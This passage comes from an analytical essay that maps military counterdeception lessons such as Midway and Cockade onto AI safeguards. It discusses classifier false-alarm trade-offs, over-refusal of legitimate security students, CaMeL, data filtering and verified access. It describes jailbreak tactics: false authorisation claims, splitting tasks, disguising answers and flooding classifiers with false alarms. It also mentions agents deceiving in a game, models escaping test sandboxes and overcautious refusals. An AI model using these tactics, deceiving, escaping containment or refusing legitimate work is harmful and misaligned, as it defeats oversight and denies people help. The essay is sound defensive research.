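AI models have made similar mistakes with honest users. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which American student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers as refusals. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, for instance by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. Among requests containing a word such as "exploit" or "payload", they refused 50.0%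 of those that mentioned authorisation and 28.7% of those that didn't.

Students may have mentioned their authorisation mainly when asking for something sensitive, which would produce a gap even if the mention had no effect. To check this, Campbell and colleagues reworded refused requests to remove the mention, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But some of those requests might have succeeded on a second try without rewording. The overall rates also imply that only about 6% of the requests mentioned authorisation, and the models date from 2024, so the effect in current models could be much smaller.

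The much newer Mythos 5.1 errs the other way because it is relatively prone to accepting unverified claims of authorisation. Both errors come from giving such claims too much weight. An attacker can make one almost as easily as an honest user can, so it should barely change a safeguard's estimate in either direction.

In a game played by AI agents, those that openly doubted a true warning did worse than those that did not. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents a choice of four rooms. Three rooms held food, which was worth more to an agent that did not have to share it. An agent that entered the fourth, the "death room", lost a point. Only one agent knew which room was the death room, and in 79 of 392 runs it behaved honestly, by identifying the room, describing it as risky or steering others away. In those runs, 44% of the agents that openly doubted the warning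 entered the death room, compared with 21% of those that did not.

The doubters would have done better by ignoring the warning and choosing at random, which leads to the death room 25% of the time. They may have suspected the informed agent of trying to keep a good room for itself. The comparison was not controlled, though, and agents may have been more likely to doubt vaguer warnings.

Suspicion was reasonable in this game, since the informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of runs. But it nearly always deceived by proposing the death room to another agent or by withholding what it knew. Casey and colleagues classified only one run as involving a false statement about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge, so the other agents should have been more suspicious of invitations to a room than of warnings about one.

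Distrust helped in another simulation, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), in which AI agents sometimes lied to customers about what they were owed. The customers, also AI agents, started with one of three levels of trust. The agents lied about equally often at every level, but customers who started with more trust detected fewer of the lies. This fits the limit on Heuer's paradox if the customers already expected to receive what they were owed, because the lies then had to change their minds. But the customers followed a fixed policy, so the result may partly reflect how the researchers defined trust.

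### The cry-wolf data

A more suspicious safeguard also raises more false alarms, which can make people ignore real ones. Heuer discussed this problem in watch offices, where staff look for signs of an attack. These staff are hard to convince that nothing is happening, because people tend to overestimate the probability of whatever they are watching for. A deceiver might therefore provoke several false alerts first, to make the staff more sceptical of the next one.

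In *Deception Maxims*, the CIA checked Whaley's data for a link between earlier false alerts and surprise. Surprise followed in 24 of the 26 engagements with earlier false alerts (92%) and in 132 of the other 198 (67%). But deception was also more common in the engagements with false alerts, occurring in 23 of the 26 (88%) compared with 115 of the other 198 (58%). If surprise depended only on whether the attacker used deception, the surprise rates would have been about 86% and 67%. Deception therefore accounts for about three quarters of the observed gap.

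Among engagements that involved deception, surprise followed in all 23 that had false alerts and in 106 of the 115 (92%) that had none. If false alerts made no difference, all nine cases without surprise would still fall in the larger group about 18% of the time. The data are compatible with a cry-wolf effect but provide little evidence for one.

The US Army manual misreports this comparison. It gives 67% as the rate of surprise for deceptions without false alerts, but that figure includes 83 engagements with no deception. The correct rate is 92%. A planner who relied on the manual would think that adding false alerts to a deception raised the chance of surprise by 25 percentage points, when the difference in the data is about eight.

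### Why most alarms are false

As the example of decoy answers showed, most of a classifier's alarms are false when attacks are rare, and the share of false alarms grows as attacks become rarer. Suppose a million requests include 100 attacks, and a classifier flags 95% of the attacks and 0.5% of the harmless requests. It will flag 95 attacks and about 5,000 harmless requests, so fewer than 2% of the flagged requests are attacks.

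About one in every 54 alarms would be an attack, so someone who dismissed them all would be right 98% of the time. Reading them all would take about 425 hours at five minutes each. A reviewer would soon have as much reason to doubt an alarm as a watch officer who has seen many false alerts, even though no deceiver had arranged the false alarms.

Changing the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The table shows the same classifier at three thresholds, assuming that its scores for attacks and for harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width.

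| Threshold | Attacks caught, out of 100 | Harmless requests flagged, out of about a million | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 87 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Middle | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Strict | 99 | 29,000 | 0.3% |

Moving from the middle setting to the strict one catches four more attacks but flags about 24,000 more harmless requests. Moving to the lenient setting removes four fifths of the false alarms but misses eight more attacks. Customers complain about false alarms, while a missed attack may go unnoticed, so a developer will feel more pressure to loosen the threshold than to tighten it.

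An attacker could add to this pressure, though this is conjecture. Suppose a group of accounts sent 10,000 harmless requests that all set off the classifier at the middle setting. If a team could read only 1,000 alarms, picked at random, its chance of seeing any particular flagged attack would fall from 20% to 7%. The developer might also conclude that the classifier was too strict.

The trick should have less effect on the classifier itself, which does not become stricter between rounds of training. It could still be vulnerable if the developer retrained it on customers' complaints. Campbell and colleagues recommend that developers learn from over-refusals. This would help honest users, but an attacker could also complain about correct refusals.

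### What more caution did to AI models

Instructing a model to be cautious can produce a similar trade-off. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested attacks in which a model has to piece together a harmful request from a long text. All three models tested became safer when given an added instruction to consider the potential harm of the combined information. But the share of harmless requests on sensitive subjects that they refused rose from 2.3% to 13.3% for GPT-5.2 and from 4.7% to 11.7% for GPT-oss-20b.

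General caution may also protect less against false stories than against other disguises. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a more careful system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) cut a model's average compliance with disguised harmful requests by about a quarter, from 25.4% to 19.0%. Compliance with requests that used misrepresentation fell by only about a seventh, from 49.4% to 42.4%. Heuer's paradox would predict this difference, though the evidence comes from one model and one set of requests.

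Extra training can make a model suspicious of the wrong things. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) tested models trained to resist prompt injection by giving them two harmless tasks together. Refusal rates for the second task were often above 50%, and in some cases up to 90%, although the models handled the same task correctly on its own. This was presumably because the planted instructions in their training had tended to come last. Adding a single word that was common in attacks also raised refusals of harmless input by 40 to 50%. An attacker can get around this by avoiding such words, which an honest user has no reason to do.

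This weakness varies between safeguards. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) gave guard models harmless prompts that contained one, two or three suspicious words or phrases. Granite's false alarm rate rose from 1.8% on prompts with one to 10.6% on prompts with three, while LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma raised no false alarms. A guard that never flagged anything would also get a perfect score on this test, so guards need to be tested on real attacks as well.

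Some newer defences stop more attacks and also block fewer harmless requests. *DoubtProbe* (2026) let through 3.3% of attacks and wrongly blocked 1.9% of harmless requests, compared with 6.0% and 5.4% for an older defence called Goal Prioritization. *TERM* (2026) reports that its method resisted more attacks and refused fewer harmless requests than seven other defences on all three models it tested.

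*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) found that a new method raised refusals of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones by 3.3 percentage points, from 12.2% to 15.6%. Two older methods raised them more, Self-Reminder by 8.3 points and the other by 16.1. All three refused fewer than 1% of ordinary questions in science, mathematics and programming, so a test that used only such questions would have missed most of the increase in refusals.

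These methods move the two bell curves of scores further apart instead of only shifting the threshold. One such method is training on difficult harmless examples. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a detector at first flagged 78% of harmless requests put inside a jailbreak's wording. After training on more examples of this kind, it flagged none of them, and only about 3% of attacks got through.

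This improvement may not extend to other kinds of harmless requests. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that such training removed false alarms on prompts similar to the added examples, but most false alarms on realistic prompts from other sources remained. The low attack rates may also rise once attackers adapt to the new defences.

### Asking what else could explain a request

Heuer did not expect warnings alone to cure an analyst's biases. In one experiment he cites, people still stayed too close to their first estimates even after researchers had shown them the error and urged them to avoid it. He recommended changing the method of analysis.

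Under Heuer's method, analysts first list several rival hypotheses, some with deception and some without, and what they would expect to observe under each. They then weigh each piece of evidence by how well it separates the hypotheses. Evidence that fits the favoured hypothesis is worthless if it fits the others equally well. Heuer also suggested having a devil's advocate argue for the possibility of deception. For very large questions, such as Soviet missile strength, he proposed a permanent counterdeception staff.

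Suppose a user asks how a piece of malware survives a restart. A defender cleaning an infected machine, a student and an attacker might all ask this in the same words, so the technical vocabulary does not help to tell them apart. A request to keep the malware hidden from a particular company's security team is much more likely to come from an attacker. A safeguard that followed Heuer's method would treat the second request as much stronger evidence of an attack, even if the first contained more alarming words.

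Heuer also advised analysts to ask what evidence was missing, which people find hard. His essay for Daniel and colleagues describes an experiment in which experienced mechanics estimated the likelihood of each cause on a list of reasons a car might not start. When researchers left three major causes off the list, the mechanics raised their estimate for "other problems" by only half as much as they should have. A language model may also have difficulty noticing what is missing from a user's persuasive account of their job, because the user chose what to include.

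Some AI defences now have a model consider a request's purpose before answering. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) trains a model on short passages of reasoning that end by stating the request's main intent. For the harmful examples, the model that writes this reasoning is told beforehand that the request is a jailbreak and what it hides. The training therefore teaches the model to reach one confident reading of a request, whereas Heuer wanted analysts to keep several open.

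*Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) comes closer to Heuer's method. A separate model reads the whole conversation and votes several times on whether the user's intent is malicious. If neither verdict leads by at least two votes, the model considers the request again along with the competing arguments. Its instructions also include a warning that both harmless and malicious requests may contain patterns typical of jailbreaks. This applies Heuer's rule about evidence, since a pattern found in both kinds of request does little to separate them. But if one model casts all the votes, it may miss the same explanation each time.

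There is less evidence on whether this kind of reasoning improves protection. In the tests for *DoubtProbe*, SelfDefend-Intent, a defence that judges intent, raised somewhat fewer false alarms than DoubtProbe but let more attacks through. Reasoning can also weaken a correct first judgement. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) describes models that recognise a request as harmful and then reason their way to answering it. Part of the proposed remedy is to have the model question its assumption that the user means well. To avoid simply making the model more suspicious, a developer would also need to have it argue for the innocent explanation.

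OpenAI has tried to make the user's intent matter less. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that penalises unsafe answers according to their severity and rewards help that stays within safe limits. OpenAI found that GPT-5, trained this way, was safer and more helpful than the older o3 on requests that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. The two models also differ in other ways, but controlled experiments gave similar results.

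If a safeguard judges only the answer, a false story about the user's purpose shouldn't help an attacker much. The attacker would have to disguise the answer or split the task into harmless parts. But honest specialists may get a general answer when they need details, as the students in the cyber defence competition did.

### Alertness and openness

People who are alert but not rushed are the most open to changing their minds, a finding that complicates Heuer's argument. Daniel and colleagues, drawing on the psychologists Janis and Mann, explain that moderately vigilant people actively look for information that contradicts their views, whereas relaxed or severely hurried people follow their existing beliefs.

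Heuer expected alert analysts to fall back on their existing beliefs, so the two accounts seem to conflict. They may differ because people can be alert to different things. Someone who worries about making a bad decision wants more evidence, while someone who worries that sources are lying trusts the evidence less.

Openness to contrary information helps a target whose existing belief is wrong, because the target will consider true reports fairly. But it also makes the target take false stories more seriously. Daniel and Herbig advise a deceiver who needs to change a target's mind to approach the target when it is open in this way.

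Longer reasoning could have the same two effects on an AI model, making it more responsive to both honest and false explanations. A developer could test this by giving a model borderline requests, some with true explanations and some with false ones, and varying how long it reasons before answering. If the model's acceptance rate rose by about the same amount for both, the extra reasoning would only have made it more lenient. The extra reasoning would be useful if it widened the gap between the acceptance rates for true and false explanations. But when an honest user and an attacker give exactly the same explanation, reasoning alone cannot tell them apart, and the safeguard needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as a verified identity.

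## Which defences held up against deception, and what are their AI counterparts?

Suspicion alone protects a target poorly, but few people have studied what stopped the deceptions that failed. Stech and Elsässer (2004) note in *Midway Revisited* that accounts of military deception are common, while accounts of anyone detecting it are rare. Rein (2018) introduces twelve case studies for the US Army in *Weaving the Tangled Web* and admits that choosing successful deceptions may leave out relevant examples. Whaley's battle lists have the same gap. Regens and Vandepeer reviewed wars from 1940 to 2021 and call the record of exposing deception "tenuous". This part of the theory therefore rests on about a dozen cases, some of which have only a few lines of description.

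### Seven deceptions that failed

The US Army manual on battlefield deception gives seven examples of failure.

| Deception | What the deceiver pretended | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Shark and Harpoon (Germany, 1941) | Eight divisions would invade south-east England | Germany had 5 landing barges and 10 fishing boats to carry them |
| Elephantiasis (Germany, 1942) | A strong force held a weak sector near Vyazma, west of Moscow | The story relied on radio alone, and the Russians attacked in superior strength |
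| Soviet radio ruses (Eastern Front) | False radio traffic, about once a fortnight | German analysts checked it against air reconnaissance and agents' reports |
| Cockade (Allies, 1943) | The Allies were about to invade France and Norway | The Allies were plainly too weak |
| Accumulator (Allies, June 1944) | A landing would follow west of the Normandy beaches | No fleet appeared on radar, and the Allies coordinated the plan badly |
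| Ironside (Allies, 1944) | A landing would follow in south-west France | The Allies could spare no ships and only reconnaissance aircraft |
| German demonstrations | Shows of force meant to distract the British | British intelligence saw through them |

The manual calls Cockade probably the largest deception failure on record. The Allies threatened Norway, Brittany and the Pas de Calais to stop Germany from moving troops to Russia, but German troops kept leaving for Russia, and the German air force avoided the battles of attrition the Allies had hoped to provoke. The Allies launched eight of the 14 small raids they had planned. One raiding party failed three times, apparently without the Germans noticing. It turned back first after sighting a trawler and then because of the weather, and on its third attempt it could not climb the cliffs.

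According to the manual, Cockade failed mainly because an invasion in 1943 was implausible. The Germans judged Allied strength from so many sources that the Allies could not control them all. But Germany had broken the scrambler on the transatlantic telephone by the autumn of 1941, and two writers hold that it overheard Roosevelt and Churchill reveal the deception on 29 July 1943. If so, the Germans did not need to assess Allied strength to see through Cockade.

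In six of the seven cases, the deception failed at least partly because the deceiver lacked the means or planned poorly, so these cases are weak evidence about how to stop a well-executed deception. The manual gives the defender all the credit only in the seventh case, the German demonstrations, and it does not explain how the British succeeded.

Some deceptions labelled failures may not have failed. Germany used Shark and Harpoon to hide its preparations against the Soviet Union, and its attack in June 1941 did surprise Stalin. These plans were also meant to support Hitler's continuing threat to Britain, which Whaley counted as a success.

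### Midway

The Battle of Midway in June 1942 is a better-documented case of a defender who was right. Japan planned a feint towards Alaska and then an assault on Midway, an American island base in the central Pacific. A second Japanese force under Admiral Yamamoto, waiting unseen to the west, would destroy the US fleet when it came to defend the island.

*A Priceless Advantage* (1993), a history published by the NSA, the American codebreaking agency, describes how the plan failed. Japan needed radio to coordinate more than 200 ships, and from March the Americans were breaking its main naval code. By 18 May they knew that Japanese aircraft would take off about 50 miles north-west of the island. Admiral Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, hurried his carriers home and moved his submarine patrols to that spot. The history quotes General Marshall's later remark that without codebreaking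 the American forces would have been "3,000 miles out of place".

The messages were open to interpretation. In mid-May, naval analysts in Washington concluded that the main Japanese force was bound for Australia, New Caledonia and Fiji. General Emmons, the army commander in Hawaii, thought Nimitz should defend Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies. Nimitz appointed a captain to argue the opposing case at every opportunity. He also considered whether Japan might be faking its radio traffic on a large scale, but found no good reason to change his mind.

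The Americans tested their source as well. Japanese messages referred to the target as "AF", which the codebreakers took to be Midway. According to Weapons and Warfare, they arranged for an uncoded message to be sent about a water shortage on the island, and soon decoded a Japanese message reporting that AF was short of water.

The Americans also deceived the Japanese at Midway. Stech and Elsässer use the battle to show how the Japanese might have detected the tactics that let American carriers ambush and sink four Japanese carriers. So the Americans had a source of information that their enemy did not control, and the Japanese lacked one.

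These cases suggest four defences: judging what the enemy can do, preparing for several possibilities, keeping a source of information the deceiver cannot reach, and looking for things that do not fit. This grouping and the AI counterparts below are inferences.

### Judging what the enemy can do

Cockade is the best evidence for judging an enemy by its capabilities instead of its apparent intentions. The Germans did not need to know what the Allies intended, because the Allies could not have invaded. The same reasoning would have exposed Shark, which had only fifteen vessels for eight divisions.

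Midway is evidence against planning around an enemy's capabilities rather than its intentions. On 25 May, Emmons warned Nimitz that he was relying too much on reports of Japanese intentions and should look at Japanese capabilities. Japan was capable of attacking Oahu, so this advice would have kept American forces in the wrong place. Emmons apologised after the battle.

Attackers can also fake their capabilities. In 1944 the Allies pretended to have twice as many divisions as they did, and the CIA's *Review Bodyguard of Lies* describes how they led Colonel von Roenne, the head of German intelligence on the western front, to overestimate their forces in England. Even a correct estimate of strength can lead to a wrong forecast. Before the 1973 war, American analysts considered whether President Sadat might start a war he knew Egypt would lose, and concluded that there would be no attack. The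 cases support judging by capabilities only when the defender has no trustworthy evidence of intentions.

The AI counterpart is to judge an answer by what someone could do with it, whatever purpose the user gives. A safeguard has an advantage over von Roenne, who had to estimate an army from a distance, because it can check the whole answer before the user receives it.

OpenAI's training on safe answers and Anthropic's exchange classifier have had encouraging results. But attackers can have the model disguise the answer or split it into harmless-looking parts, which is their version of the faked army.

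The greater difficulty is content that has both good and harmful uses. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may want the same paragraph about a virus. A safeguard that checks only the paragraph has to treat them alike, so it either helps the attacker or refuses the researcher. Such a safeguard repeats Emmons's mistake by ignoring good evidence about intentions where it exists.

### Preparing for more than one possibility

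A target that prepares for several possibilities can survive a wrong belief. Daniel and colleagues think purely misleading deceptions are rare because prudent commanders seldom rely on one forecast. Even the Germans who expected a landing at Calais kept forces along the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg.

Elephantiasis may be another example. Nobody knows whether the Russians saw through the false radio traffic or thought they could beat even the force it described. If they thought they could win either way, their decision didn't depend on whether the story was true.

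A clearer case comes from the weeks before Midway. Japan planned to refuel seaplanes from a submarine at French Frigate Shoals, about 500 miles west of Oahu, then fly them on to observe Hawaii. Codebreakers in Hawaii correctly expected a reconnaissance flight, but their colleagues in Washington feared a large attack. Nimitz ordered patrols of the shoals. The submarine's captain found an American ship anchored in the lagoon, came back two days later, found it still there and gave up. The ship would have blocked the refuelling whether the seaplanes were meant for reconnaissance or for an attack.

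One ship was a small commitment, but preparing for every threat can exhaust a defender's resources, and an ambiguity deception exploits that. In 1944, threats to several parts of Europe helped keep German troops in Norway and the Balkans when Germany needed them in France. The historical support for this approach is therefore thin, and the advice holds only where a precaution takes few resources.

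Some precautions take far fewer resources in software than in war. A general who sends a division to Norway has one fewer for France, whereas a developer can apply the same restriction to every session at once. For example, an AI agent that summarises email does not need permission to delete it. Without that permission, a planted instruction to delete everything will fail even if the model tries to follow it.

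Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) took this idea further in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which introduced a system called CaMeL. It uses two models:

- One model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted material. It writes a short program to carry out the request.
- The other model reads the untrusted material, such as emails or web pages. It can extract information from the material but cannot use any tools.

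Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks rules before each action. Text in an email therefore cannot add a step to the program. It can still supply false data, such as a wrong address, but a rule can stop the system from sending a private file to an address from an untrusted source.

On AgentDojo, the test suite for prompt injection, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this protection, a fairly modest drop from 84% for a system with no defence. It also used nearly three times as much input and output text, and someone has to write its rules. Strict rules will interrupt users with requests for approval, and people who see many of them tend to approve them without reading. The system also doesn't protect the accuracy of what the user reads, so a planted instruction can still make a summary of an email false.

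CaMeL's separation comes from its design, so its protection does not depend on recognising planted instructions. A model trained to ignore instructions in the part of the input reserved for data still has to recognise them. Two of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues retested used this kind of training, and adaptive attacks got past both.

The restriction also has to exist outside the prompt. A properly closed network would have contained the Claude models that broke out of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, even though they misread their surroundings.

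CaMeL does little against jailbreaks because it protects the user's instructions from interference by others, and in a jailbreak the harmful instructions come from the user. For dangerous knowledge, the nearest equivalent is to remove the material from the training data, so that a fooled model has less to reveal. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

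That result is especially relevant to models whose weights anyone can download. Someone who has the weights can run the model without its classifiers and train away its refusals, and account reviews and access limits do not apply. Filtering is one of the few safeguards that remain in the downloaded model.

Filtering has a serious gap, though, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in their input, for instance through a search tool. Filtering also removes knowledge that honest biologists want, and it suits some subjects much better than others. A developer may be able to cut out most text on enhancing pathogens, but the knowledge needed to break into a computer overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to program or defend one. A larger model might also work out some of what the filter removed, so a filter that worked at 6.9 billion parameters may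 not work at the size of the leading systems.

### Keeping a source the deceiver cannot reach

Midway provides strong evidence that an independent source helps a target resist deception, and the British experience of deceiving Germany supports the same conclusion. In England, the British controlled the entire German spy network, the island was isolated and few German reconnaissance aircraft got through. In the Mediterranean and North Africa, some German agents remained independent and kept reporting what they saw and heard. Daniel and colleagues found that deception there was harder, less precise and less predictable. This is one of the better comparisons in the literature because the same deceivers faced the same enemy in both places, although the two theatres also differed in other ways.

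The Soviet radio ruses failed for a similar reason, because the Soviets sent false radio messages but did nothing to alter what German aircraft and agents reported. *Deception 101* (Caddell, 2004) accordingly advises against relying on only a few sources or collection methods. Caddell also thinks nobody will ever write a complete method for dealing with deception.

An independent source can still fail. American radio intelligence lost track of Japan's carriers after 17 November 1941, three weeks before Pearl Harbor. In Korea in 1950, MacArthur's staff explained away warnings from such a source.

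Worse, a target may wrongly think that the deceiver cannot influence a source. Germany trusted its agents in England partly because it had few other sources, and it excused glaring errors in their reports. German intelligence also paid each spymaster according to how well his agents performed, which gave him a reason not to ask whether the British had turned them. Even so, this posture is the best supported of the four.

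The AI counterpart is verified access, which requires users to prove who they are before they can use a less restricted model such as Anthropic's Mythos. The proof comes from documents, employers and payment records, which users cannot create by prompting the model.

Suppose one applicant in 1,000 means harm, and the check approves 95% of honest applicants and 5% of harmful ones. Only about one in 19,000 approved users then means harm, but approved users also face weaker safeguards. If an attacker is 20 times as likely to get dangerous help from the less restricted model, the 5% who pass cancel out the benefit of keeping out the other 95%. A developer therefore has to judge the check and the weaker safeguards together.

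Credentials can be forged, stolen or lent to a colleague, and an approved employee may be the attacker. The example of the German spymasters suggests that a company may also be slow to suspect a customer it has approved and earns money from. Having someone other than the sales staff recheck approved accounts would reduce this problem.

Verifying that a user is a real security tester also doesn't show that the company whose network they want to attack has consented. This matters because Mythos 5.1 is susceptible to unverified claims of authorisation. If approved users can unlock the riskiest help with such a claim, the developer is requiring independent evidence when it grants access but relying on the user's word afterwards. It would be better to tie access to a list of systems that the customer has shown it may test.

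Verified access is a serious obstacle for some honest people. Students, independent researchers and people without the right documents may have a genuine need and no way to prove it. Others may not want to give an AI company their passport details. The check also does not stop anyone who can get similar help from a model with downloadable weights, so its value depends partly on how far those models lag behind the restricted ones.

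### Looking for what does not fit

Whaley and a colleague, Busby, developed a theory of detecting deception from incongruities. A fake must differ from the real thing somewhere, so an analyst who knows what the real thing looks like can search for the difference.

Accumulator shows how this might work. The Allies suggested that a fleet was approaching, but a real fleet would have shown up on radar and brought aircraft and jamming with it. The US Army manual offers the absence of these signs only as a possible explanation for Accumulator's failure. Hitler also still expected the main attack at Calais, so Accumulator may have failed because another deception was working.

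Stech and Elsässer explain that analysts so often miss such signs because deception is fairly rare. When something looks odd, analysts usually blame a faulty sensor or a gap in the reporting, and they are usually right. An analyst cannot tell from a single blurred photograph whether fog or an enemy's smoke screen caused the blur. Over many reports, though, accidents should vary from place to place, while a deceiver has to make every channel fit the same story.

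R. V. Jones added that an analyst should look at the spread of the data as well as the average, because false signals may have a normal average but vary too little. He also recommended experiments that make the enemy reveal more, and the message about Midway's water supply was one such experiment.

An incongruity is useful only if innocent causes rarely produce it. Stech and Elsässer give the example of detecting krypton gas in a country suspected of enriching uranium. They say enrichment produces krypton, but engineers also use the gas to find leaks in pipelines. Suppose the chance of a secret programme is 10%, and a programme would produce detectable krypton 90% of the time. If leak testing would produce it only 5% of the time, finding krypton raises the chance of a programme to 67%. If that figure is 60%, the chance rises only to 14%. A government that wanted to frighten its neighbours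 could also release the gas on purpose.

The argument for looking for incongruities is sound but mostly theoretical. The record contains few clear cases of a defender exposing a good deception this way.

Anomaly detection applies the same idea to AI systems, and it has had at least one notable success. In September 2025, Anthropic detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about thirty organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers told the model that it worked for a legitimate security company and split the operation into innocent-looking tasks. This deceived the model, but at its peak the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second, which hardly fits a human team doing routine tests. Anthropic closed the accounts as it found them, but the attackers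 had already broken into a small number of the organisations.

The accounts' behaviour revealed the attackers when single messages did not, but patterns of behaviour take time to emerge. Pramod and colleagues' monitors had the same delay. Detecting a pattern after a week may stop a long campaign, but it is too late if the first answer was dangerous.

Jones's advice about spread suggests also testing whether requests vary too little. An automated attacker might send requests at a normal average rate but at overly regular intervals, or vary the wording while always asking for the same few facts. Honest customers also run automated programs, so regular timing alone is weak evidence. It would be much stronger evidence if the sender claimed to be one person typing by hand. Attackers who know about the test can add random delays, but these would at least slow them down.

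Single messages offer much less to check. If an attacker asks exactly what a student would ask, nothing in the message is incongruous.

### Limiting the harm after a deception succeeds

Some of these defences depend on noticing that a user is lying, while others limit the harm even if nobody notices. One inference from the military cases is that defences which limit harm will last longer, because the protection provided by the ship in the lagoon did not depend on predicting Japan's plans correctly.

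This argument is stronger for AI systems because attackers can try repeatedly. Expected harm is the chance that an attacker succeeds multiplied by the harm that success allows. Suppose a developer improves a safeguard so that it lets through one attempt in 1,000 instead of one in 100. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success falls from 63% to about 10%. Over 10,000 attempts, the chance is close to 100% with either version, so the improvement hardly reduces expected harm. A restriction that removes 90% of the harm a success allows still reduces expected harm by 90%, however many times the attacker tries.

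The evidence from 2025 fits the prediction fairly well. Adaptive attackers defeated most of the defences that had to recognise an attack, while CaMeL and data filtering, which don't have to, did well in tests by the people who proposed these defences. Such results have been unreliable before, and researchers have not tested both kinds of defence against the same determined attackers over several years.

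Restrictions can also become less effective over time. A data filter protects less as models get better at finding and combining information, and one configuration mistake can undo a network restriction. Detection is easier to repair. Anthropic blocked the Fable 5 jailbreak within three weeks, whereas a developer that finds a gap in its data filter may have to retrain the model. A safeguard that fails often but is fixed within days could therefore protect better than a restriction that fails once and stays broken.

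The prediction is most convincing for an AI agent's actions, because software can block an action completely. It is weaker for dangerous information in a model's answers, because permission settings can't take back an answer a user has already read, and attackers can fool the content checks meant to stop it. To test the prediction, evaluators could freeze several safeguards of each kind, let attackers adapt to them every six months for two years, and record how many attacks succeeded and how much harm each success would allow.

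### When an assistant has to take people's word

A critic could object that these defences make sense for a fortress but not for a general assistant. An assistant is useful because people can tell it about themselves. It should explain a diagnosis differently to a nurse than to a frightened patient, but it cannot demand documents from either. Ignoring everything users said about themselves would protect it from false stories but make it much less useful.

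One reply is that most personal statements don't give the user access to anything dangerous. Someone who falsely claims to be a beginner gets a simpler explanation, and nobody is hurt. A developer can have the model accept such statements and be strict only about claims that would get the user help it would otherwise refuse.

For those claims, how much a user's word should count depends on how much harm the answer could do. Let B be the benefit of answering an honest user, H the harm of answering an attacker, and q the chance that the user is an attacker. Answering does more good than harm if (1 − q)·B is greater than q·H, or equivalently if q is below B/(B + H).

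Suppose q is one in 1,000 for a question, and a stated profession halves it to one in 2,000. The statement should then change the decision only when the harm is between about 1,000 and 2,000 times the benefit, since the model should answer below that range and refuse above it regardless. An identity check that lowers q to one in 19,000 raises the upper limit to about 19,000 times the benefit. Unsupported claims therefore deserve some weight in a narrow range of cases, and verified claims in a much wider one. Nobody can measure benefit and harm this precisely, but very large harms are so far above the range that the exact figures don't matter.

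The critic can fairly answthat requiring proof hurts people without credentials most. Someone who fears that a violent partner is tracking their phone cannot prove it, and may need the answer today. Judging the content helps, since the model can explain how to find and remove a tracker without explaining how to install one secretly. It helps less when protection and attack require the same knowledge, as they often do in computer security. A developer can reduce the harm by accepting more kinds of proof, such as a teacher vouching for a class or a volunteer organisation vouching for its members, though each new kind also gives an attacker something else to forge.
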